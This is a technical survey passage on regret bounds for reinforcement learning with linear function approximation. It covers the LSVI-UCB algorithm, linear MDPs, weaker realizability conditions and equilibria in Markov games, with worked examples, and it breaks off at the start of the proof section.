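# Provably efficient reinforcement learning with linear function approximation, from one agent to many

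## What was known before 2019, and the concepts the theory uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. It aims to collect as much reward as it can, but at first it does not know how its actions change the state or which ones earn reward. It has to learn this by trying actions, and it loses reward when it tries bad ones. Much of the theory concerns how much reward it loses this way and how much play it needs before it acts almost as well as an agent that knew the rules from the start.

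By 2019, theorists had nearly solved the problem of efficient reinforcement learning when there are few enough states to list. Most problems of interest have far too many, so practitioners describe each state and action by a vector of numbers, called its features, and let the agent generalise between situations with similar features. The simplest version assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features. For that case, *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm that has polynomial bounds on both running time and data and doesn't need a simulator that lets it try any state at will. Later papers extended the argument to games with several agents. All of this work uses older results and tools.

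### Episodes, values and regret

In an episodic Markov decision process, an agent acts in episodes of H steps. At step h, the agent sees a state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state s′ drawn from the distribution P_h(· | s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of three rooms, numbered 1 to 3, in episodes of H = 3 steps. Every episode starts in room 1. Going left always succeeds, and in room 1 it means staying put. Going right succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the agent left. Any action in room 3 earns a reward of 1, and all other actions earn 0.

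A policy π fixes which action to take in each state at each step. Its value V_h^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s. The action-value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The best achievable values, V* and Q*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V*_{h+1}(s′)],  V*_h(s) = max_a Q*_h(s, a),  V*_{H+1} = 0.

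An agent that knows the transitions can solve this backwards, which is called value iteration. At step 3 in the corridor, V* is 1 in room 3 and 0 elsewhere. At step 2, going right from room 2 is worth 2/3 and going left is worth 0, so V*_2(2) = 2/3. Room 1 has value 0 at step 2 because it is too far from the reward. At step 1, going right is worth 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is the highest value any policy can achieve.

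Regret measures what a learner loses by not knowing this. If it plays policy π_k in episode k, its regret over K episodes is the sum over k of V*_1(s_1) − V_1^{π_k}(s_1), where s_1 is that episode's starting state. An agent that flips a coin between left and right reaches room 3 in time with probability (1/2 × 2/3)² = 1/9. Its regret is 1/3 per episode, or 300 after 900 episodes, growing in proportion to K. The usual target is slower growth, like √T, where T = KH is the total number of steps.

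A regret bound also gives a sample complexity, which is how much the agent must play to find a policy within ε of the best. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and the regret over K episodes of H steps is at most C√T, where T = KH. The average loss per episode is then at most C√(H/K). So a policy picked at random from the K that the agent played is, on average, within ε of optimal once K reaches C²H/ε².

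### Worlds small enough for a table

A problem is tabular when the agent can keep a separate entry for each combination of its S states and A actions. The successful tabular algorithms rely on optimism. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) analyses one called upper confidence bound value iteration (UCBVI). It estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies, runs value iteration with a bonus added to every entry, and acts greedily on the result. In its simplest form the bonus is of order H/√N, up to logarithms, where N counts the visits to that entry. Rarely tried actions therefore get high estimates, and if an estimate is too high, it falls as the agent tries the action and the bonus shrinks.

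Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. With high probability the inflated values are at least the true optimal ones, so the regret of an episode is at most the gap between the inflated value and what the policy really earns. That gap is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way. Leaving out a factor of H, an entry with n visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. There are HSA entries, one for each combination of step, state and action, and they share T visits, so these sums total at most 2√(HSAT). Multiplying by H gives regret of order √(H³SAT). A finer bonus based on the observed variance of the next state's value removes a factor of √H and leaves √(H²SAT).

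Azar and colleagues in fact stated their bound as √(HSAT), for large T, because they assumed the same transitions at every step. If transitions can change with the step h, each room is effectively a different state at each step, so HS replaces S and the bound gains a factor of √H. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, stated a lower bound for this setting, under which no algorithm can improve on √(H²SAT) by more than logarithmic factors. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) later proved it rigorously in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. They write the bound as √(H³SAT), but their T counts episodes rather than steps, so the bound is the same.

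Regret cannot exceed T, since each step loses at most 1, so a bound of √(H²SAT) is informative only when T exceeds H²SA. This threshold is impractically large when there are many states. Go, for example, has up to 3^361 board positions, around 10^172. The lower bound holds for every algorithm, so a better algorithm will not help unless the problem has further structure that the agent can exploit.

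### Linear rewards, one step at a time

One such structure, the linear bandit, was well understood before 2019. It has a single decision per episode (H = 1), each action has a known feature vector φ of dimension d, and the action's expected reward is the inner product of φ with an unknown vector θ. Trying one action therefore gives the agent information about the others. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, proved that the best possible regret is of order d√T when the actions form the unit sphere. Their bound for general compact sets of actions is larger by only a logarithmic factor. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, improved the logarithmic factors using a new concentration inequality for least-squares estimates from adaptively gathered data. Neither paper's bounds depend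 on the number of actions, which may be infinite.

The estimation method behind these algorithms is ridge regression. Given past features φ_τ and observed outcomes y_τ, it picks the weight vector w that minimises

Σ_τ (y_τ − w·φ_τ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term favors weights that fit the data, and the penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights small where the data do not determine them. The solution is w = Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ y_τ, where Λ = Σ_τ φ_τφ_τᵀ + λI is the Gram matrix.

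Λ tracks how much data the agent has in each direction of feature space. Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the agent has seen the feature (1, 0) 99 times and (0, 1) three times, with outcomes averaging 0.5 in both cases. Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The fitted weights are 0.495 and 0.375, because the penalty λ pulls the weight with fewer samples further towards zero. The uncertainty for a feature φ is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is 0.1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1). For (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never seen, it is about 0.40, as if the agent had seen it roughly six times, counting λ as one observation. When every state-action pair has its own coordinate, the formula reduces to 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of visits to the pair. This is essentially the tabular bonus.

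In a bandit problem, an action does not affect later states, so the agent never has to give up reward now to reach an informative state later. Jin, Yang and colleagues point out that naively applying linear-bandit algorithms to problems with H steps gives regret exponential in H.

### Least-squares value iteration without exploration

An algorithm for the multi-step linear case, least-squares value iteration (LSVI), already existed. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) traces it to Bradtke and Barto in 1996. LSVI follows value iteration but replaces the unknown expectation with a regression. Working backwards from step H, it computes the target r + max_a Q_{h+1}(s′, a) for every past visit to step h, where r and s′ are the observed reward and next state, and fits these targets by least squares on φ(s, a).

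LSVI estimates values from data but does not specify how the agent should collect the data. The common approach was to act greedily with some random actions mixed in. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) showed that this can be extremely slow, using the corridor above with S rooms instead of three. Until the agent first reaches the far end, every reward in its data is zero, so every fitted value is zero and it chooses actions at random. Reaching the far end takes at least 2^(S−1) − 1 episodes on average, which is more than 500 trillion for 50 rooms. This bound holds for any choice of features. Using data from a fixed exploratory policy does not solve the problem either if that policy rarely visits the parts of the environment that matter.

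In the corridor, the agent needs a plan that runs over many steps towards a place it knows little about. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this deep exploration in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. Their method adds random noise to the fitted values. It performed well with linear features in experiments, but they proved regret bounds only for the tabular case.

### Many estimates at once

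Optimism works only if the error margins hold simultaneously for all the estimates the agent uses. The standard tool for proving this is the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent.

Requiring many estimates to be accurate at once widens their error margins surprisingly little. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 1,000 independent observations between 0 and 1 lies within 0.043 of its mean with probability at least 95%. For a million such averages to all lie within their margins with the same confidence, it is enough that each has a failure probability of at most 0.05 divided by a million, which widens the margin only to 0.094. In general, covering N estimates at once widens the margin by a factor of about √(log N), because the failure probability of each estimate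 falls exponentially in the square of its margin.

When N is infinite, as it is for the set of all linear functions w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ R, we can replace the set with a finite subset that approximates it. The covering number is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. For weights in a ball of radius R in d dimensions, (1 + 2R/ε)^d points are enough. To prove this, we add points to the ball as long as each new one is more than ε from all the others. When no more fit, every point of the ball is within ε of a chosen one. Balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius R + ε/2, so comparing volumes gives the bound. Since ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, weights within ε of each other give predictions within ε of each other.

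For d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 21^10, or about 17 trillion, functions. The logarithm of that number is only about 30, so the union bound widens the margin by a factor of about 5.5. Because the logarithm is proportional to d, the factor needed to cover all linear functions grows like √d. The result is uniform concentration, meaning that sample averages are accurate for every function in the class at once, up to a small error of order ε.

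Tabular analyses had already faced this problem. Suppose the estimated transitions must accurately predict the average of every value function on S states with values between 0 and H. The worst case is always a function that takes only the values 0 and H. There are 2^S such functions, so the union bound introduces a factor of √S. Algorithms whose analysis includes this factor have regret of order √(H³S²AT). Azar and colleagues avoided it in the leading term by applying concentration only to V*, which is fixed before any data arrive, and handling the difference between V* and its estimate separately. LSVI raises the same difficulty because the function Q_{h+1} in its regression targets is computed from the data.

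### Several agents

In a Markov game, m agents act at once. The joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best response is the optimal policy there. What it means to solve the whole game is less obvious. A game with one state and one step shows the options. Two drivers, Ann and Bob, meet at a crossing, and each entry gives Ann's reward, then Bob's:

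| | Bob goes | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.25 |
| **Ann waits** | 0.25, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/2 and earns 0.5 on average.

A traffic light that shows green to a randomly chosen driver and red to the other does better, earning each driver 0.625 on average. Neither driver gains by disobeying it. A driver on red who goes gets 0 instead of 0.25, and a driver on green who waits gets 0.75 instead of 1. This is a correlated equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent gains by changing its action after seeing its own recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires only that no agent gains by committing to a different policy before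 seeing its recommendation. The traffic light also gives a CCE, because a driver who committed to always going or always waiting would earn 0.5 on average.

With only two actions per player the two tests are equivalent, since a driver who commits to going changes the outcome only when the light is red. With three or more actions, a CCE can include recommendations that an agent would rather disobey once it sees them. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) defines these equilibria for Markov games in terms of values. A joint policy is an ε-approximate CCE if no agent can gain more than ε by switching to its best response to the others. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same inequality, but the agents must randomise independently. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. In two-player zero-sum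 games the three notions are equivalent in the sense that if each player keeps its own part of a CCE and drops the coordination, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

Independence also makes Nash equilibria hard to compute. The conditions for a CCE in a one-step game are linear inequalities in the joint action probabilities, so a linear program can find one. A Nash equilibrium requires each joint probability to be the product of the players' individual action probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

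The right complexity class for finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD, which contains search problems whose solution must exist because a path in a certain directed graph has to end somewhere. The graph can be exponentially large, and nobody knows how to find the end in polynomial time in general. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the usual label for hard problems, NP-complete, does not fit because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the yes-or-no question of whether one exists is trivial and only the search is hard.

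Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in PPAD, for four or more players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), two groups soon extended the proof to three players. Chen and Deng then extended it to two. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), approximating a Nash equilibrium for two players with n actions each is still PPAD-complete, even when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially in n. These games are general-sum Markov games with one state and one step, so learning theory for general-sum games mostly aims at correlated equilibria and CCE instead.

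Even a CCE is tractable only in some settings. In games that go on forever with discounted rewards, one might want a stationary policy, which ignores the step number. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with just two players. The proof uses turn-based games, where only one player moves in each state, so there is nothing to coordinate and every CCE is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness to games in which a single player controls all the transitions. Policies that may depend on the step avoid this hardness, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists their CCE as learnable with polynomial time and data. With a finite horizon H, an algorithm that knows the game can work backwards from the last step, as in the corridor,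 but it solves a one-step game in each state instead of taking a maximum as it would for a single agent.

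## The linear MDP assumption and the LSVI-UCB algorithm (2019)

To make LSVI explore, Jin and colleagues added a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), as linear-bandit algorithms do. They called the result LSVI-UCB, for "upper confidence bounds". Their guarantee assumes that the environment is a linear MDP, which ensures that the true values that LSVI estimates are linear in the features.

### Linear rewards and linear transitions

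A Markov decision process is a linear MDP if there is a known feature map φ, which turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers, such that at every step h

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_h,  P_h(· | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(·).

The vector θ_h and the d signed measures that make up μ_h are unknown. Each measure assigns a number, possibly negative, to every set of states in the state space 𝒮. The probability that the next state falls in a set B is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the corresponding measure of B. To fix the scale, the definition also requires that ‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ 1 for every state s and action a, and that ‖θ_h‖ and ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ are both at most √d.

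Under this assumption every policy has a linear Q function. The proof substitutes the definition into the Bellman equation:

Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + ∫ V_{h+1}^π(s′) P_h(ds′ | s, a)
= φ(s, a)·[θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1}^π(s′) μ_h(ds′)].

The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is the weight vector. Its length is at most √d + H√d ≤ 2H√d, because values never exceed H. The policy can be any function of the state.

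Every tabular problem is a linear MDP, because we can give each state-action pair its own coordinate. The dimension is then d = SA, which is 6 for the three-room corridor with two actions. The feature vector φ(s, a) has a 1 in the coordinate for (s, a) and 0 elsewhere, and the same coordinate of μ_h is P_h(· | s, a).

In a more useful case, the features are non-negative and sum to 1. Each μ_h^(i) can then be any probability distribution over states, and φ(s, a) gives the weights for mixing these distributions. With d = 2, the feature vector (0.3, 0.7) means that the next state comes from the first distribution with probability 0.3 and from the second with probability 0.7. The agent knows the weights but not the distributions.

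Those distributions may range over infinitely many states, so the transition model can have infinitely many unknowns even when d = 2, and no algorithm could learn them all from finite data. For a given value function V, LSVI-UCB needs only the d averages ∫V dμ_h^(i). In the mixture example, these are the average values of the next state under the first and second distributions. Jin and colleagues call the algorithm "model-free" because it doesn't need to learn the full transition model.

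### What the assumption demands of the features

The probabilities out of any state-action pair must be non-negative and sum to 1. So in a linear MDP, φ(s, a)·μ_h(𝒮) = 1 for every s and a, and φ(s, a)·μ_h(B) ≥ 0 for every set B (Jin and colleagues, Proposition A.1). The equality means that all feature vectors lie on a single hyperplane of dimension d − 1. Because ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d, it also means that no feature vector is shorter than 1/√d.

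These constraints are easy to violate by accident. A feature map that sends one action to φ and another to −φ can't belong to a linear MDP, because if the first action's transition probabilities summed to 1, the second's would sum to −1. The proof of the d√T lower bound for linear bandits uses the unit sphere, which contains many such pairs, so the bound did not carry over directly to linear MDPs with two or more steps. In 2019 the best possible dependence on d was unclear.

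### The algorithm, line by line

At the start of each episode k, LSVI-UCB has k − 1 past episodes in memory. The state, action and reward at step h of episode τ are s_h^τ, a_h^τ and r_h^τ, and φ_h^τ denotes the features of that state and action. The algorithm then does the following.

1. Set Q_{H+1} = 0.
2. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1:
   - Λ_h = Σ_τ φ_h^τ (φ_h^τ)ᵀ + λI
   - w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_h^τ [r_h^τ + max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^τ, a)]
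   - Q_h(s, a) = min{ w_h·φ(s, a) + β√(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H }
3. For h = 1, 2, …, H: observe s_h and take the action with the largest Q_h(s_h, a).

The algorithm plans in the backward pass and acts in the forward pass. The first two lines of the backward pass compute the Gram matrix and run ridge regression on LSVI's targets. The third adds the bonus and caps the result at H, since no true value is larger. The algorithm stores w_h and Λ_h and evaluates the formula for Q_h only at states it has visited, rather than tabulating Q_h over all states.

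LSVI-UCB reruns its regressions from scratch in every episode. A transition from the first episode stays in the data, but its target changes whenever Q_{h+1} changes. The targets therefore depend on the data, and most of the work in the proof is handling that dependence.

### One update by hand

Take the mixture example with d = 2, H = 2 and λ = 1. After four episodes the agent is computing Q_1. It has twice tried an action with features (1, 0) and twice one with features (0.5, 0.5). The rewards follow θ_1 = (0.2, 0.6), which the agent doesn't know, and the pass over step 2 has already supplied estimated values for the four next states:

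| Features | Reward | Estimated value of next state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The two observations of (1, 0) add 2 to the top left entry of the Gram matrix. The two of (0.5, 0.5) add 0.5 to every entry, and λI adds 1 on the diagonal. Written row by row,

Λ = [3.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5],  Λ⁻¹ = [0.3, −0.1; −0.1, 0.7].

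The features weighted by their targets sum to 1.8 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.5, 0.5) = (3.1, 1.3). Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ gives

w = (0.93 − 0.13, −0.31 + 0.91) = (0.8, 0.6).

Suppose the agent now faces a state with three actions, whose features are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It has never tried anything with features (0, 1). With β = 1, to keep the numbers readable, the estimates are:

| Features | Fitted value | Bonus | Q_1 |
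|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | √0.3 ≈ 0.55 | 1.35 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | 1.15 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | √0.7 ≈ 0.84 | 1.44 |

The agent would choose (1, 0) again if it used only the fitted values, but the bonus makes it choose (0, 1). The data also give some reason to try (0, 1). Mixing in half of the second distribution raised the average target from 0.9 to 1.3, so a fit without the penalty λ would estimate 1.7 for the pure second distribution. The penalty reduced that estimate to 0.6. After the agent tries (0, 1), the bonus there falls from 0.84 to 0.64.

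The effective number of observations, 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), is about 3.3, 5 and 1.4 for the three actions. The theory requires a β of order dH, which would be 4 in this example even before constants and logarithms. All three estimates would then exceed the cap of 2, so the actions would tie. In general, the bonus drops below H only after the effective number of observations reaches the order of d², so the theoretical version of the algorithm rates all actions as equally promising for a long time.

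### What the algorithm guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of Jin and colleagues sets λ = 1 and β = c·dH√ι, where c is an absolute constant, ι = log(2dT/p) and p is the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, the total regret is then at most of order √(d³H³T)·ι. The bound doesn't include the number of states or actions.

The regret bound becomes informative when T exceeds d³H³. With ten features and ten steps per episode, that is a million steps before constants and logarithms, regardless of the number of states. In a tabular problem, however, d = SA, and the bound is worse than the best tabular one, √(H²SAT), by a factor of SA√H, which is about 10 in the corridor. Jin and colleagues expected a variance-based bonus to remove the √H, and later work also reduced the power of d.

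When every episode starts in the same state, the regret bound also gives a sample complexity, which Jin and colleagues put at about d³H⁴/ε². This must be the number of episodes, since the bound on the average loss per episode is √(d³H⁴/K). The number of steps is H times larger. They describe the procedure as running for d³H³/ε² episodes, but for that many episodes their theorem guarantees an average loss of √H·ε rather than ε.

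The running time is polynomial, of order d²AKT, and the memory is of order d²H + dAT. Updating Λ⁻¹ after a new observation takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into finding the best action at every stored next state, because each of up to K states requires A evaluations of the bonus, at d² operations each. Since T = KH, the running time grows with the square of the number of episodes. With d = 10, A = 10, H = 10 and 100,000 episodes, the algorithm needs roughly 10^14 operations, which is a lot for so small a problem.

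### Two earlier results with extra help

Lin Yang and Mengdi Wang had studied the same kind of transition model a few months before in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019), assuming a simulator and rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. They found a near-optimal policy from about d/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This rate also requires that the features of every state-action pair be a weighted average of the features of a small set of "anchor" pairs. A simulator removes the exploration problem, since the learner can choose d representative pairs and sample each as often as it likes. In the corridor, the learner could start every trial next to the reward.

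Yang and Wang's second paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space* (2019), does not need the simulator. It assumes that P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′), where the agent knows the features φ and ψ but not the matrix M. Their algorithm, MatrixRL, estimates M by ridge regression and plans optimistically over all matrices close to the estimate. Its regret is of order H²√(d³T), or H²d√T under a stronger condition on ψ. The first bound has the same dependence on d as LSVI-UCB's but an extra factor of √H.

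MatrixRL has finitely many unknowns, the entries of M, and its regression targets are built from ψ(s′), which does not change as the agent's value estimates change. One confidence region for M therefore covers every value function at once. In LSVI-UCB, the unknown measures μ_h replace Mψ, so the algorithm cannot rely on a single confidence region in this way.

### When the model is slightly wrong

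Real transitions are unlikely to be exactly linear in anyone's features. Jin and colleagues call a process ζ-approximately linear if some choice of θ_h and μ_h gets every reward right to within ζ and every transition distribution right to within ζ in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any set of states. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that LSVI-UCB then has regret of order

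√(d³H³T) + ζdHT,

up to logarithms. The bonus multiplier has to grow with the episode number, as β_k = c·(d√ι + ζ√(kd))H, because more data average out random noise but not a systematic error in the model.

The second term grows linearly in T, adding ζdH² per episode, so the final policy can be that far from optimal however long the agent plays. The total reward in an episode is at most H, so the guarantee is empty unless ζ is well below 1/(dH). With ten features and ten steps per episode, the model's probabilities must be accurate to better than one percentage point for every state and action. The result still shows that small errors don't make the algorithm fail completely.

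Setting β_k also requires knowing ζ. In *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Vial, Parulekar and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm that doesn't need ζ and keeps memory and time per episode bounded as K grows. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes the requirement that the model be accurate everywhere. It analyses a variant called Robust-LSVI that has the same regret, √(d³H³T) + ζdHT, when ζ measures an average error instead of the worst one. A few badly modelled states then add little to the regret if they have little weight in the average.

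### Is linearity of the transitions necessary?

LSVI represents values with linear functions and never estimates transition probabilities. Even so, Proposition 5.1 of Jin and colleagues limits when one can assume linear values without also assuming linear transitions. Suppose there are finitely many states and each has at least two actions with different features. If the Bellman update of every linear function is linear under every policy, then the transitions must be linear in φ.

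The proof isolates one transition probability at a time. Let s₀ be a state with two actions whose features differ, and let Q₀ be a linear function whose values at those two actions differ by 1. Consider two policies that choose different actions from this pair at s₀ and agree everywhere else. The Bellman updates of Q₀ under these policies can differ only through the chance of landing in s₀, so their difference at (s, a) is P_h(s₀ | s, a). The difference of two linear functions is linear, so this probability is linear in φ(s, a). The same argument works for every s₀.

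Jin and colleagues point out that their proof uses linearity only for the functions V that LSVI-UCB can produce, which are maxima over actions of a linear function plus a bonus, capped at H. It is enough that the expectation of each such V at the next step is linear in φ(s, a). This condition is formally weaker than a linear MDP, but it is awkward to verify because the class of functions includes the bonuses and so depends on the algorithm.

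Three weaker conditions don't refer to the algorithm at all:

| Condition | What must be linear in φ | Polynomial data, without a simulator | Polynomial time as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Linear Bellman completeness | The Bellman update of every linear function | Yes | Known for few actions or deterministic transitions |
| Linear Q^π | The Q function of every policy | Yes | Known for deterministic transitions |
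| Linear Q* | Only the optimal Q function | Impossible with exponentially many actions | Impossible unless NP = RP |

### If only the optimal values are linear

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that under the last condition alone, any reliable method needs a number of samples exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller, even with a simulator. The condition still looks the most natural, because an agent that knew the d weights of Q* could act optimally by choosing the highest-valued action in each state.

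The construction uses the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold exponentially many vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each vector is the feature of one action, and the hidden weights equal one of them. Trying a wrong action therefore reveals almost nothing about which action is right. At the last step, the advantage of the best action is exponentially small.

Assuming that the best action beats the second best by a fixed margin in every state rules out that tiny advantage, but it makes the problem tractable only with a simulator. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved that the problem remains hard without one. In its example, each non-terminal state is labelled by one of exponentially many actions, and one secret action leads to high reward. Every other action moves the agent to another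 state with probability at most 1/2, and otherwise ends the useful part of the episode. The rewards along the way reveal nothing about the secret action. To learn anything, the agent must guess that action or survive to step H, and the chance of surviving at least halves with each step. A simulator could place the agent at step H directly.

Both lower bounds need exponentially many actions. When there are few actions and the optimal value functions are linear, a polynomial amount of data is enough, but an earlier result showed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) builds on that result. It shows, under a stronger hypothesis about how hard problems in NP are, that the running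 time must be exponential in the number of features and the horizon.

### If every policy's values are linear

Linear Q^π extends the requirement from the optimal policy to all policies. Linear MDPs satisfy it, as the two-line proof above shows, but so do other processes. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) shows that the difference comes entirely from states where all actions have the same Q value under every policy. Two actions in such a state may have identical features even if they lead to different next states. In a linear MDP, actions with identical features must have identical transitions.

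If the choice of action matters more than slightly in every state, the process is a linear MDP. If there are states where it hardly matters, the agent can pass through them with arbitrary actions and treat the whole passage as one long step, which again leaves a linear MDP. The agent doesn't know in advance which states to skip. Weisz and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns this along the way from a polynomial amount of data, but it has to solve optimisation problems for which they had no efficient method.

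Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, made the computation efficient when transitions are deterministic, while rewards and starting states may be random. Their algorithm estimates the value of its current policy from the total rewards that follow an action. Normally such data no longer reflect the current policy once it changes. The algorithm avoids this by freezing the policy at each state where it has explored all actions well. After an episode, it finds the last step at which it took a poorly explored action and records only the reward from that step on. The record stays valid because all later actions followed the frozen policy. The regret is of order √(d²H⁵T), where T is the number of steps.

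The hardness returns when Q^π must be linear only for a restricted set of policies. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) proves computational hardness when that set consists of either greedy or softmax policies.

### If Bellman updates preserve linearity

Linear Bellman completeness is the condition that matches LSVI most closely. For every weight vector w there must be another, w′, such that

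φ(s, a)·w′ = r_h(s, a) + E[max_{a′} φ(s′, a′)·w].

The true answer to each regression in LSVI is then a linear function. The condition concerns only the maximising policy, so Proposition 5.1 does not apply to it. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that the condition is strictly weaker than linear transitions, although Yang and Wang's paper on simulators presents the two as equivalent. For example, suppose every action earns 1/2 and the only feature is the constant 1. Updating a constant gives another constant whatever the transitions are, so the condition holds. A linear MDP with this feature would also need the same distribution of next states after every action.

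Zanette and colleagues also showed that neither linear Bellman completeness nor linear Q^π implies the other. Adding features never breaks linear Q^π, but, as Ke and colleagues note, it can destroy Bellman completeness because there are then more linear functions whose updates must be linear.

LSVI-UCB's bonus term √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is not linear in φ, so once the algorithm adds it to Q_{h+1}, completeness no longer guarantees that the next update is linear. In a linear MDP this doesn't matter, since the expectation of any function of the next state is linear in φ. Zanette and colleagues avoided bonuses with an algorithm called ELEANOR, which adjusts the weight vectors of all H steps together, within their margins of error, to maximise the value of the starting state. Every value function stays linear, and a polynomial amount of data is enough. If completeness holds only approximately, the extra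 regret grows with √d rather than with d as in Theorem 3.2. But the joint optimisation is not convex, and nobody knew how to carry it out efficiently.

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, returned to bonuses, designing new ones whose Bellman updates are linear. Their algorithm needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) samples and a similar amount of time. This is polynomial for any fixed number of actions A, but the exponent grows with A, so the algorithm is practical at best for very few actions. They also assume a bound on the length of the weight vectors, which can grow without limit under completeness alone. In a linear MDP, the weights automatically satisfy the bound 2H√d.

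With deterministic transitions, the number of actions matters less. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) handles large action sets, but needs a subroutine that maximises linear functions over the features of all states and actions. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* needs only the best action in a given state, which an agent with finitely many actions can find by checking each one.

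At each step of the episode, the 2026 algorithm collects a small set of policies whose features span all the directions that any policy can reach. It then estimates the reward at each step separately, which avoids estimating the weights of Q, however large they are. In July 2026, the paper still listed as an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists for random transitions and many actions.

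## How the 2019 proof works, and where the covering number enters

LSVI-UCB works if every regression is accurate to within its bonus. The estimates are then at least the true optimal values, and the regret is at most a multiple of the summed bonuses of the state-action pairs the agent visits. Linear-bandit theory already guarantees this accuracy for a regression whose targets do not depend on the data. But LSVI-UCB computes its targets from the data, so Jin and colleagues needed a guarantee that covers every target the algorithm could produce.

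### A target computed from its own data

Let V_{h+1} be the algorithm's current value estimate for step h + 1, and let (P_hV)(s, a) be the expected value of V at the next state after taking action a in state s. Each stored transition gives the regression a noisy observation of (P_hV_{h+1})(s, a), with error

η_τ = V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^τ) − (P_hV_{h+1})(s_h^τ, a_h^τ).

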